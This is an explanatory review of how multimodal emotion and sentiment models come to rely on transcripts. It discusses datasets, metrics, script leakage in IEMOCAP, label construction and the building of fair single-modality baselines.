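# Reliance on text in multimodal emotion and sentiment recognition: how to detect it, why it arises and what it shows about understanding

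## What multimodal emotion and sentiment models do, and what counts as a shortcut

Multimodal sentiment analysis predicts how positive or negative a speaker is from text, audio and video together. Multimodal emotion recognition is a related task that usually predicts a category, such as anger or joy, instead of a point on a scale. Each type of input is called a modality. Text means the transcript, audio the voice, and video the face and body. The reason to use all three is that tone and expression can change what the words mean. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Meet Text-Centric Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, give the example of "That's great!", which reads as praise on the page but becomes sarcasm when the speaker adds an eye-roll and a sharp tone.

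Many of these systems get most of their score from the transcript. Text reliance is the degree to which a model's output depends on the transcript rather than on the voice or face. It is not an error in itself, since people put much of what they feel into words. It becomes a problem if the output depends on the wrong words, or if the answer was in the face and the model didn't use it. These cases can look identical in a table of results.

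### One clip, from recording to score

In a YouTube video, a speaker says, "And quite honestly I wish I've seen this over the summer." It is hard to tell from the words alone whether the opinion is positive or negative. But the speaker smiles and nods while saying it, and the clip's five raters gave it an average score of 1.6 on a scale from -3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). The clip belongs to CMU-MOSI, a dataset of video-blog opinions that Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016) introduced in *MOSI*.

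To get from the recording to a prediction, someone first transcribes the speech, and software aligns each word with its moment in the audio. Other software measures the voice: its pitch, its energy, and a set of coefficients that summarise the frequencies in the sound. A third program tracks the face, recording 16 "action units" (small muscle movements, such as a lowered brow), 68 landmark points, the head's position and the direction of gaze. The clip is now three streams of numbers, and a model $F$ has to turn them into one score:

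$$\hat{y} = F(t, a, v)$$

where $t$, $a$ and $v$ stand for text, audio and video.

The sentiment model in *MOSI* was simpler. It left out the voice and used the words plus four gestures that a human coder had marked: smile, frown, nod and head shake. The predicted score for the clip was 0.14 from the words alone, which is practically neutral, and 1.97 from the gestures alone. With both, it was 1.4, close to the true score of 1.6.

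For each word and gesture, the joint model has one feature for "this word with this gesture" and another for "this word without it", and a linear regression learns a weight for each feature. A word's effect on the prediction can therefore depend on the speaker's face. Zadeh and colleagues had seen this kind of dependence in the data. Clips containing "really" leaned positive when the speaker smiled and negative when the speaker frowned, whereas clips containing "love" stayed largely positive even with a frown. This is a cross-modal interaction, in which the effect of one modality on the prediction depends on the content of another.

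An additive model has no such effects. Its score is a sum of separate scores, one per modality:

$$\hat{y} = f(t) + g(a) + h(v)$$

The summer clip doesn't actually need more than that. Near-neutral words plus a happy face add up to something positive.

### Fusion, early and late

Fusion merges the streams. In early fusion, the model joins the features of all modalities at the start and learns from the joined sequence. In late fusion, each modality first goes through its own network, and the model merges the outputs. Yang and colleagues use "late fusion" for combining separate decisions, while Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *CH-SIMS*, also use it for networks that merge intermediate representations and continue computing. The difference matters because a model that only averages three separate scores is additive however it is trained. The Tensor Fusion Network, which Zadeh, Chen and Cambria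 (2017) proposed in *Tensor Fusion Network for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, instead multiplies every number in the text representation by every number in the audio and video representations. Each combination can then have its own weight, although a network that can represent interactions between modalities may still learn none.

Researchers train all of these networks on the dataset in question. Other models are large language models that accept more than text. Omni-modal models accept text, audio and images or video, while audio language models accept only text and sound. Typically, encoders convert the sound or pictures into vectors that the language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes out its answer. As Yang and colleagues describe, a user can prompt the model without changing its parameters, perhaps with a few worked examples, or fine-tune it on labelled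 clips.

If a model has only been prompted, and not trained on a dataset's labels, quirks in that dataset's training clips are less likely to explain its mistakes, unless the clips were in its pretraining data. Withholding the transcript from a model that can process speech does not withhold the language, because the recording contains the words as well as the tone.

### The datasets

Five datasets recur in this literature. *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) presented CMU-MOSEI, the much larger successor to CMU-MOSI. IEMOCAP (Busso and colleagues, 2008) consists of acted conversations between two people, and MELD (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018) consists of conversations from the sitcom *Friends*. According to *Dynamic Fusion-Aware Graph Convolutional Neural Network for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), IEMOCAP and MELD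 were still the most widely used conversation datasets. The fifth dataset, CH-SIMS, is in Mandarin.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI | YouTube monologues, 89 speakers | 2,199 clips from 93 videos | Sentiment from -3 to +3 |
| CMU-MOSEI | YouTube monologues, about 1,000 speakers, 250 topics | 23,453 sentences from 3,228 videos | Sentiment from -3 to +3; six emotions, each from 0 to 3 |
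| IEMOCAP | Ten actors in pairs, scripted and improvised | 10,039 turns, about 12 hours | Emotion categories; ratings of valence, activation and dominance |
| MELD | Scenes from *Friends*, often with several speakers | 13,708 utterances from 1,433 dialogues | Seven emotions; three sentiment classes |
| CH-SIMS | Films, TV series and variety shows, 474 speakers | 2,281 clips from 60 videos | Sentiment from -1 to +1 |

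Valence, activation and dominance are scales for how pleasant, excited and forceful a speaker seems. Later work often keeps only some of IEMOCAP's categories. For instance, *Multimodal Fusion via Hypergraph Autoencoder and Contrastive Learning for Emotion Recognition* (2024) uses six (happy, sad, neutral, angry, excited and frustrated).

In CH-SIMS, unlike the other datasets, each clip has four labels: one each for the transcript, the audio, the silent video and all three together. In one clip, the speaker's words translate as "It is too unexpected". The text label is positive, the audio label is weakly positive, and the video and overall labels are negative. This clip is a conflict item, meaning that at least one modality points to a different emotion from another modality or from the overall label.

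### The metrics, and what they can hide

Two-class accuracy is the share of clips for which the prediction falls on the correct side of zero. Some papers count clips with a true score of exactly zero as non-negative, while others exclude them. Seven-class accuracy is the share of clips for which the prediction and the true score match after both are rounded to the nearest whole number from -3 to +3. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the prediction and the true score. Correlation, usually Pearson's $r$, measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the true scores. It ranges from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

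Two-class accuracy, the coarsest of these metrics, is the least likely to reveal reliance on text. For the summer clip, the joint prediction of 1.4 is correct on two classes but wrong on seven, because it rounds to 1 and the true score of 1.6 rounds to 2. The words-only prediction of 0.14 is also correct on two classes, because it is just above zero, so a model with no access to the smile scores the same on this metric as one that used it. The same thing happens with another clip in *MOSI*, where a speaker praises a film's fight scenes while shaking their head. The true score is 1.4, and the words-only prediction of 2.3 and the joint prediction of 1.44 both count as correct.

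F1 is supposed to guard against lopsided classes. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's picks that are right, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When there are several classes, researchers average the F1 values, often weighting them by class size. This average can also be misleading. In the CH-SIMS results that Yu and colleagues report, an early-fusion baseline has the highest F1 (81.91) of any network trained only on the overall label. Its two-class accuracy is 69.37%, and its predictions have a correlation of -0.04 with the true scores.

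The class balance of the test set explains the result, since 317 of the 457 clips (69.37%) are negative or neutral. A model that always answers "not positive" has a precision of 0.6937, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8191 for that class. The network had almost certainly learned to give the same answer for every clip. A similar mistake is easy to make with MELD, where nearly half of the utterances are neutral. Anyone judging a claim about integration should also look at the correlation or the scores for each class.

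### Three claims that get run together

"The model just reads the text" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Reliance on text can mean that text is the most informative modality. This is a claim about the data and the features, and it may be true even if no model does anything wrong. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) quantify this by splitting the information that two modalities carry about a label into redundancy (both have it), uniqueness (only one has it) and synergy (it appears only when one looks at both). The standard example of pure synergy is a label that is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it.

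For CMU-MOSEI, Liang and colleagues estimated 0.49 bits of information unique to language, 0.03 unique to the other modality, 0.26 shared and 0.04 synergistic. Information unique to language thus makes up about 60% of the total, and synergy about 5%. For MUStARD, a sarcasm detection dataset, they estimated 0.30 bits of synergy and only 0.01 unique to either modality. Human raters who judged 50 examples from each dataset found a smaller difference, with synergy at about 18% of the total in MOSEI and about a third in MUStARD. They hardly agreed with one another on MUStARD. Synergy probably does matter more in MUStARD than in MOSEI, but the exact shares are not very reliable.

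A different claim is that the model exploits spurious correlations, which are accidental links between words and labels. A shortcut is any cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is meant to measure, and that stops working when conditions change. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of "movie", which occurs more often in negative than in positive training clips in MOSEI. A model that rates a clip lower because it contains "movie" has taken a shortcut. A model that rates a clip higher because it contains "great" relies on text just as much, but this is not a shortcut because "great" expresses sentiment.

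Finally, a model can be criticised for not combining modalities even where the answer requires it. MELD contains the line "Great, now he is waving back", spoken in a flat tone with a frown. Poria and colleagues list the text as positive, yet the label is disgust. A model that answers "joy" here has failed to use the voice and face to interpret the words. A model that answers "disgust" does not necessarily combine them, because an additive model, which sums separate contributions from each modality, can also get there if it gives frowns enough weight. But an additive model cannot let the same flat voice make its prediction much more negative when the speaker says "great" and have no effect when the speaker reads out a bus timetable. Showing that a model does this requires many clips, or the same words spoken in different voices.

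Text can be a model's strongest modality even if the model combines modalities and doesn't rely on accidental words. The baselines in *MOSI* come close to showing this. Words alone reach a correlation of 0.46 with the true scores, and gestures alone reach 0.36. Concatenating the two sets of features gives 0.49, and because the regression is linear, that model only adds their separate contributions. Features that pair words with gestures give 0.53. The gain is small, and human raters reach 0.83, but this model depends mostly on words and still benefits from the combination. It may also rely on accidental words, but that is a separate problem, because shifting its weights from "movie" to "great" would leave it just as reliant on text.

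People misread experiments when they confuse dependence on text with a shortcut or a failure to combine modalities. *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed one modality at a time from the CMU-MOSI test clips given to a trained network. Performance fell sharply without text but showed no statistically significant drop without audio or video. This shows that the network depended on text, but not that it used a shortcut or failed to combine modalities, because even an ideal model would show much the same pattern on a dataset where the voice and face add little.

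### The order of the checks

It makes sense to examine the data first, then the trained model, and finally purpose-built test items, because each result limits how one can interpret the next.

1. Comparing labels with transcripts. How much of the answer do the words give away before anyone trains a model?
2. Single-modality baselines, which are models trained and tested on one modality only. How high does a text-only model score, and how much does that leave for the voice and face to add?
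3. Removing or corrupting one modality in a trained model. Which inputs does this particular model depend on?
4. Comparing the model with an additive one. Does it use cross-modal interactions, or would a sum of separate scores do as well?
5. Out-of-distribution tests, on data whose links between features and labels differ from those in the training data. Do the words that the model relies on still predict the label once the accidental links have changed?
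6. Conflict items, first for speech and then for video. When the words point one way and the voice or face another, which of them determines the output?

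## Checking how much the words alone reveal about the labels

The way a dataset is built can make the transcript alone enough to predict the labels. This depends on how its creators chose the clips, what material the annotators worked from, and how often the same sentences recur.

### How the clips got their labels

In CMU-MOSI, the wording determined which clips got a sentiment score. Zadeh and colleagues first had two trained annotators mark the parts of each transcript where the speaker expresses an opinion, belief or feeling. The rules were about language and covered direct statements of a feeling, reports of someone else's opinion, and remarks that imply one, such as "I would never recommend watching this movie." This produced 2,199 opinion segments and 1,503 objective ones. Only the opinion segments were scored for sentiment, so a segment in which a speaker grimaces while reciting a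 film's plot has no score.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, watched and scored each video clip, with a reminder to judge the speaker's sentiment and not their own. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They could see the speaker's face and hear the voice, but every clip also contained an opinion stated in words.

For CMU-MOSEI, Zadeh and colleagues accepted only videos whose uploaders had supplied a punctuated transcript, and cut the videos into sentences at the punctuation marks. Three crowdworkers then rated each sentence, using a procedure modelled on those of MOSI and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a text-only dataset.

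*Computational Modeling of Human Multimodal Language* (Liang, Salakhutdinov and Morency, 2018), a longer report on the same dataset, describes how the videos were selected. Sentences sampled at random from YouTube monologues were mostly neutral. To get more strong opinions, the team used a text-only sentiment model to find the most polarised videos and sent those for labelling. These videos, together with 500 polarised videos from an older dataset, supplied about 16,000 of MOSEI's 23,500 sentences. Roughly two thirds of the dataset therefore comes from videos chosen for strong sentiment, mostly on the basis of their words. A video with bland wording and an angry delivery was unlikely to be selected this way.

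At least three annotators judged each IEMOCAP utterance. They watched the videos and judged the turns in order, so they had the voice, the face and the conversation so far. *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019) reports that agreement was lower on scripted utterances (66.0%) than on improvised ones (83.1%).

MELD allows a rare comparison of labels made with and without video, because its utterances had already been labeled for an earlier dataset, EmotionLines, by annotators who read only the transcripts. Poria and colleagues had three new annotators label everything again with the video available. Most labels stayed the same. The EmotionLines annotators had agreed that 2,772 utterances, about 19% of the total, were not neutral, but could not agree on a specific emotion for them. One of these was "This guy fell asleep!", which the new annotators labeled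 as anger once they could see the speaker's face and hear the raised pitch. With video, the three annotators chose three different labels for only 89 utterances.

Agreement also rose, from 0.34 to 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Poria and colleagues credit the extra modalities. But the first labels came from five crowdworkers per utterance and the second from three briefed graduate students, so some of the improvement may come from better annotators.

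### How often separate labels disagree in CH-SIMS

When annotators judge all the modalities together, a single label can't show which one they relied on. CH-SIMS avoids this by labelling each modality separately, although the audio label also reflects the words. Where the text and audio labels differ, it is probably because of how the words were spoken.

In *Evaluation of data inconsistency for multi-modal sentiment analysis*, Wang and Wu (2024) counted the disagreements in CH-SIMS v2.0, an expanded version of CH-SIMS with 4,402 labelled clips. They called a clip conflicting if two of its single-modality labels were more than 1 apart. The labels range from -1 to +1, so one of the two must be positive and the other negative. By this strict definition, 661 clips (15%) conflict.

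They also compared each separate label with the overall one:

| Label | Contradicts a positive overall label | Contradicts a neutral overall label | Contradicts a negative overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25.87% | 8.78% | 27.23% |
| Audio | 14.52% | 7.56% | 13.91% |
| Video | 16.79% | 8.01% | 15.27% |

The text label differs from the overall label most often. Wang and Wu don't say whether these percentages cover the whole dataset or only the 661 conflicting clips. If they cover the whole dataset, someone who read every transcript perfectly would still get the overall label wrong for about a quarter of the positive and negative clips. If they cover only the conflicting clips, that share could be much lower.

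In *EmoMM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled CH-SIMS v2.0 clips with MOSI clips that they had relabelled one modality at a time. They found that the overall label was closest to the text label. The two results are compatible. Sun and colleagues measured the average distance between labels, so a neutral transcript in a weakly positive clip adds little to the distance for text, whereas a count of contradictions may treat it like any other mismatch. Half of their clips also came from MOSI, where every segment contains a spoken opinion.

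### When the script gives away the answer

IEMOCAP has a different problem because different pairs of actors performed the same scripts, and a line from an angry scene is likely to be angry every time. A model trained on four of the five pairs and tested on the fifth has already processed many of the fifth pair's scripted lines, along with their labels. A text-only model can then score well by recognising the lines, which is known as script leakage. An audio-only model benefits much less because the fifth pair's voices are new to it.

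Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, measured the effect by dividing the data in three ways. The first was random. The second kept each pair of actors entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The third did the same and also tested on one script while training on the others. Their text-only models did clearly better under the first two divisions than under the third. Their audio-only models did better under the random division, which lets the same voices appear in both sets, but about equally well under the other two. The similar audio results under the second and third divisions suggest that the third's smaller training set mattered little.

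The text advantage that earlier papers had reported on IEMOCAP disappeared when the training and test data shared no speakers or scripts. A text model built on BERT, a pretrained language model, had an average recall of 55.2% over four emotions, compared with 56.0% for audio and 25% for guessing. Combining text and audio gave about 65%. The overlap in scripts had also distorted the choice of model, because the larger text network looked better only when the test lines had appeared in training.

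Leakage doesn't explain every case in which text outperforms audio. Pepino and colleagues ran the same comparison on MSP-PODCAST, a podcast speech dataset whose training and test sets share no speakers. Text scored 51.0% and audio 45.7%, even though the transcripts came from automatic speech recognition. Text can have a real advantage in unscripted speech, but much of its apparent advantage on IEMOCAP came from repeated lines.

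Many IEMOCAP results are open to this objection. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports that half of earlier studies divided the recordings at random, and Pepino and colleagues found that most of the other studies they knew of divided them by speaker, which still allows the same script to appear in both the training and test data. Dividing by dialogue, as in *GatedxLSTM* (2025), doesn't solve the problem either. It keeps each conversation together, but when two pairs of actors perform the same script, one performance can end up in the training data and the other in the test data.

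Checks for exact duplicates also miss script leakage. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) compared the complete text of each dialogue across the training, validation and test sets. It found 134 duplicates among DailyDialog's 1,000 test dialogues, one in MELD and none in IEMOCAP. But actors rarely deliver a whole scene word for word, and a single changed word makes two performances count as different. A check for script leakage has to compare individual lines and allow for near matches.

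*Multimodal and Multi-view Models for Emotion Recognition* (2019) reports accuracy about 3% higher on scripted than on improvised IEMOCAP speech, even though human annotators agreed less on the scripted part. This is a weaker hint that models recognise lines, since a gap of that size could have other causes.

The safest remedy is to hold out scripts as well as speakers. If this leaves too little data, researchers can at least report results for the scripted and improvised parts separately, as *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems* (2023) recommends so that papers can be compared. If a text-only model outperforms an audio model only on the scripted part, researchers should first suspect leakage.

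### Measuring how much a transcript reveals

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, estimated how much the transcript reveals about the emotion in three datasets: MELD, CMU-MOSEI and eNTERFACE'05. eNTERFACE'05 has 1,287 recordings of people reading sentences, each written to express one of six emotions.

Their first measure uses the NRC VAD Lexicon, a word list that scores each word for valence, arousal (also called activation) and dominance. They average the word scores in each transcript to get a point in three dimensions, then average the points of each emotion's training clips to get a prototype for that emotion. They assign each test clip the emotion with the nearest prototype, and the measure is the share of test clips assigned correctly. The method ignores word order, so "good" counts as positive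 even in "not good".

For the second, they give OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 the transcript without the sound and ask it to pick an emotion from the dataset's list. The model receives no training on the dataset, so it has to choose based on the meaning of the words.

The third is a linear probe. A pretrained network turns each transcript into a vector, called a sentence embedding, and a simple linear classifier learns to predict the emotion from the vector. Only the classifier is trained on the dataset. Its score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

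| Measure | eNTERFACE'05 | CMU-MOSEI | MELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list and nearest prototype (accuracy) | 0.733 | 0.388 | 0.188 |
| GPT with the transcript only (accuracy) | 0.818 | 0.536 | 0.601 |
| Linear probe on sentence embeddings (macro F1) | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

eNTERFACE'05 scores far higher than the other datasets on all three measures. The probe's perfect score is due to script leakage, since the speakers share a closed set of sentences and each sentence belongs to one emotion. GPT, which hasn't seen the labels, scores 0.818. The difference roughly shows how much the probe gains from having seen the sentences before, rather than from finding emotion in them. This is why it's worth running both kinds of measure. If a trained probe does much better than a capable language model that has seen no labels, researchers should check the dataset for repeated sentences.

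The words in MOSEI reveal twice as much about the labels as those in MELD when measured with the word list, but slightly less when measured with GPT or the probe. Jing and Laban note this disagreement without explaining it, but their set-up suggests several possible reasons.

One explanation is that the measures pick up different things. People reviewing products and films say "I loved it" or "it was terrible", and a word list handles this well. Sitcom dialogue has fewer such words, and its emotion depends more on phrasing and situation, which GPT can partly infer from a whole sentence. GPT may also have learned the scripts of *Friends* from its pretraining data.

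The label sets differ as well. Jing and Laban's MOSEI clips have six labels and no neutral class. MELD has seven labels, and a model that always answered "neutral" would be right on 48% of the test utterances, so GPT's 0.601 on MELD is less impressive than it looks. The nearest-prototype method ignores how common each emotion is, so it doesn't benefit from the large neutral class, and its 0.188 is only just above the 0.143 expected from picking one of the seven labels at random.

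The neutral class can't be the whole explanation, because GPT reached 0.548 from the transcript alone on a sample of 704 MELD utterances with balanced classes. It reached 0.575 when the preceding turns were included, which is a fairer test of what the words reveal because MELD's annotators could see the conversation.

MOSEI's labels probably lower its scores too. Its annotators rated the strength of six emotions separately, and Jing and Laban kept only the strongest. In 12.7% of the utterances, two or more emotions tie for strongest, and no method can reliably guess which one became the label.

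Finally, the scores leave out some of the data. GPT gave no usable answer for about 15% of the MOSEI transcripts and almost none of the MELD ones. Counting those as errors would lower its MOSEI accuracy from 0.536 to about 0.46. Jing and Laban also dropped 536 MELD utterances because none of their words were in the lexicon. These averaged 2.4 words and included lines like "Okay." and "What?", where the transcript presumably reveals least, so the MELD scores would probably be lower on the full test set.

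I am wary of any single ranking here because the probe's gap of 0.03 is small, GPT's accuracies have different baselines, and the word list is crude.

 

The safer conclusion is that a transcript reveals much less about the labels in MOSEI and MELD than in eNTERFACE'05, and that it is unclear whether it reveals more in MOSEI or in MELD.

### Evidence from intent detection

Intent detection is a related task in which a model classifies what a speaker is doing, such as thanking, joking or taunting. In *Text Takes Over*, Mullick, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied its two main multimodal datasets, MIntRec (20 intents) and MIntRec2.0 (30 intents). The best model on both was Mistral-7B, a language model that they fine-tuned on the transcripts alone. It reached 82.9% on MIntRec and 65.2% on MIntRec2.0, while the best of the small multimodal networks reached 72.8% and 58.6%.

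To find out which modalities each clip needs, they ran one multimodal network per dataset on all seven combinations of text, audio and video, replacing the missing inputs with zeros. They assigned each clip to the smallest combination that gave the right answer. Text alone was enough for 69.7% of the clips in MIntRec and 57.9% in MIntRec2.0. Adding the clips that needed text with audio, video or both brought the totals to 91.0% and 94.0%.

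The totals are less reliable than they seem. If no combination of inputs gave the right answer, the clip was counted under the combination that gave the true label the highest probability, and these networks were wrong on more than a quarter of MIntRec and about two fifths of MIntRec2.0 even with all three inputs. The totals also describe what one network used, which may differ from what a clip requires. However, a human check supports the same conclusion. Annotators judged text sufficient for 82.5% of a MIntRec sample and 80.6% of a MIntRec2.0 sample, which is more than the networks managed.

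Mullick and colleagues then removed every clip that at least two of three models could classify from text, which was about 70% of MIntRec and over half of MIntRec2.0. On the rest of MIntRec, Mistral-7B fell to 32.4% and the best small multimodal network to 27.8%. Mistral-7B still got 72.2% on a random subset of the same size, so the drop is not mainly due to having less data.

Text models were bound to score lower after filtering, because the filter removed the clips that such models get right. The remaining clips also include mislabelled and ambiguous ones that no modality would settle. GPT-4o is a more useful comparison because it wasn't used in the filtering. Before filtering, adding six video frames barely changed its accuracy on MIntRec (60.4% without, 59.5% with). After filtering, adding the frames raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 52.9%. This suggests that the text-solvable clips had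 obscured some real use of the frames, though the filtered test set has only 108 clips and the gain amounts to about nine of them.

### Bias, or how people express themselves?

Mullick and colleagues call all this textual bias, including cases where someone says "I am sorry" and the label is "apologise". That seems too broad, because people mostly apologise in words, so the words should usually reveal the label. More than 85% of the clips labelled as apologies, thanks or greetings could be classified from the text alone, compared with under 25% for taunting and flaunting, which depend more on delivery.

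A better test is whether the link between words and label would hold in new recordings. "Sorry" would still signal an apology, but a line from an IEMOCAP script would signal anger only if people were performing that script, so a model that relies on the line has learned a shortcut. MOSEI falls in between. Its speakers do express opinions in words, but using a text model to find the videos probably made the words more decisive than they are in ordinary monologues. One could check this by measuring transparency separately on the roughly 7,500 sentences that its creators sampled at random, after adjusting for the larger share of neutral ones.

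The dataset's purpose also matters. If the goal is to score product reviews, there is no reason to remove clips that can be labelled correctly from the text alone, because the system will have to process plenty of them in use. But evidence that a model integrates its inputs has to come from the minority of clips that can't be labelled reliably from the transcript, and an average score over the whole test set reveals very little about performance on those, even if the sample is representative.

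## Building and reading single-modality baselines

Judging a particular multimodal system requires knowing how well a comparable model does with each modality alone, as well as how much the dataset's transcripts reveal. The case for such a system usually rests on the gap between its score and that of a text-only baseline. Researchers can easily inflate this gap by accident if they use an outdated text encoder in the baseline or tune the full model more carefully than the text-only one.

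### Which models to train

With text, audio and video, a complete set has eight models:

1. A constant predictor, which ignores its input and always gives the most common training label (or, for a score, the median training score).
2. The strongest available text-only, audio-only and video-only models.
3. A model for each pair of modalities.
4. The full model.

The trained models should all have the same clips, labels, number of preceding utterances and tuning effort. Researchers should choose the settings on validation data, train each model several times with different random seeds, and report the mean and spread instead of the best run.

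People often skip the constant predictor or replace it with something weaker. In *MOSI*, Zadeh and colleagues used a baseline that draws a random score between -3 and +3. If the draw is uniform and the true score is $y$, the baseline's average absolute error is $(y^2+9)/6$, whereas always answering 0 gives an error of $|y|$. The difference is $(|y|-3)^2/6$, which is never negative, so always answering 0 is at least as good on every clip.

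Leaving out the score from always giving the most common answer can change how one reads a result. In *Multimodal Multi-loss Fusion Network for Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained audio-only models on two standard kinds of hand-designed sound features. The models' two-class accuracy was about 46% on CMU-MOSI and 67% to 68% on CH-SIMS, and Wu and colleagues suggest that sentiment is easier to hear in the films and TV shows of CH-SIMS. But always answering "not positive" scores 69.37% on the usual CH-SIMS test set. The audio models scored lower than that, so their improvement over CMU-MOSI probably reflects the class balance of CH-SIMS.

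The same problem affects comparisons between modalities. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) describes the modalities in CH-SIMS as nearly balanced, with a relative gap of 3.7%, compared with a 22% lead for text in CMU-MOSEI. In Wu and colleagues' results for CH-SIMS, text alone reaches 79.2% and their best audio model 74.7%. These scores look close, but text improves on the constant predictor by 9.8 points and audio by 5.3.

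### A recent set of baselines on MELD and IEMOCAP

Wang and Beigi (2025) report nearly the full set of baselines for one system in *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations with Identity-Based Transfer Learning*. They first removed clips in which the speaker was off screen or the audio didn't match the transcript, which left 1,966 of MELD's 2,610 test utterances.

| Inputs | MELD accuracy | MELD weighted F1 | IEMOCAP accuracy (four emotions) |
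|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.1% | 57.9% | 66.2% |
| Video | 42.3% | 41.8% | 52.1% |
| Video and audio | 48.7% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Text and video | 61.2% | 60.9% | 71.6% |
| Text and audio | 62.5% | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| All three | 64.8% | 64.3% | 74.3% |

Adding audio and video to text raises accuracy by 6.7 points on MELD and 8.1 on IEMOCAP. Wang and Beigi ran no significance tests, but the gain on MELD, measured on almost 2,000 clips, is too large to be explained by the choice of test clips. It is less certain that video helps a model that already has text and audio, since it adds only 2.3 points on MELD and 1.4 on IEMOCAP.

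The video model did learn something, even though its 42.3% accuracy on MELD is lower than the roughly 48% that always answering "neutral" would get. Wang and Beigi weighted the training errors so that mistakes on rare emotions such as fear counted more than mistakes on neutral clips, which sacrifices some accuracy on neutral, the largest class. On weighted F1, the video model gets 41.8%, while always answering "neutral" would get only about 31%.

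The table has no audio-only row. The audio input is, unusually, a single vector per utterance from a speaker recognition network, which Wang and Beigi adapted to emotion using acted recordings. They acknowledge that a fixed vector can't follow changes of tone within an utterance. But the vector can help identify the speaker. Because the main characters of *Friends* appear throughout MELD, some of the gain from audio could come from the model learning which characters are more often angry or cheerful.

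The text baseline can also be beaten. Wang and Beigi trained their text encoder on other emotion datasets, then froze it and fed it one utterance at a time. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) trained a small classifier on features from DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, and reached a weighted F1 of 60.9% with MELD's manual transcripts. Jing and Laban got about the same accuracy from a GPT model that had no training on MELD. The three studies used different subsets of the data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the advantage over a strong text model is probably nearer to three or four points than to seven.

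### How a weak text model makes fusion look useful

*Stronger Baseline for Robust Results in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Yang and Ogata, 2021) changed the text encoder on CMU-MOSI while keeping the type of network the same. It compared GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, with two versions of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that represents words in context. One RoBERTa version had extra training on judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

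| Text encoder | Text only | Text, audio and video (best single model) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| RoBERTa-large with extra training | 86.7% | 86.0% |

The best three-modality model scores 8.6 points higher than the GloVe text baseline but 0.7 points lower than the matching text baseline, so comparing it only with GloVe would wrongly credit fusion with a gain. *MIAR* (2026) also found that results depend on the encoder. Before any fusion, text features from the language model ChatGLM outperformed those from the older BERT on both CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI.

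A weak audio or video encoder biases the comparison in the other direction. Yang and Ogata's audio-only models were right 50% to 52% of the time and their video-only models 56% to 58%, with correlations below 0.2. A full model can't gain much from inputs like these, however good its fusion is. Wu and colleagues reached 71% accuracy on the same dataset from audio alone after fine-tuning a pretrained speech network.

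Weak baselines have taken a new form with large language models. In *Multi-Granularity Sentiment Integration for LLM-Based Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept a language model's weights fixed and trained a small adapter that turns audio and video features into four extra input vectors. With ChatGLM3-6B, accuracy on CMU-MOSI rose from 63.7% to 89.6%. They take this as a sign that prompting alone fails to exploit the non-text evidence.

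But the 63.7% comes from a model that was given only text and had no training on the dataset, while the adapter was trained on the dataset's labels. Most of the 26 points could therefore come from learning the task, including how the annotators used the scale. The adapter also receives a summary of the text, which it uses to adjust the audio and video features. A fair text-only baseline would train the same adapter on the same labels with the audio and video features blanked out. The choice of language model matters too, since Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.0% from the transcript with no training and gained 5.8 points from the adapter.

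Some new papers also use old baselines. *Vision-Guided Text Prompt Tuning for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares its model on CMU-MOSEI with text-only scores of 82.1% for BERT and 83.3% for XLNet, another language model from the same period. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had already reported text-only scores of 86.3% with neutral clips left out and 84.8% with them counted as non-negative.

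### Strong text models beside the best multimodal scores

Two other recent studies provide context for the text-only scores. *Multi-Modal Sentiment Analysis with Dynamic Attention Fusion* (2025) compares BERT with a three-modality model on CMU-MOSEI. In *Beyond Generative Decoding*, Wen and Tan (2026) fine-tuned the omni-modal model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and replaced its written answer with a small output layer that predicts the sentiment score directly. For comparison, the table includes the multimodal scores from *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (2025), which are among the highest for both datasets.

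| Study and condition | MOSI, text only | MOSI, multimodal | MOSEI, text only | MOSEI, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, single utterances | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, with earlier utterances | 88.5% | 89.7% | – | 88.0% |
| Wen and Tan, equal training budget | 87.3% | 85.4% | – | – |
| Wen and Tan, best settings | – | 89.1% (mean of four seeds) | – | 87.1% (one run) |
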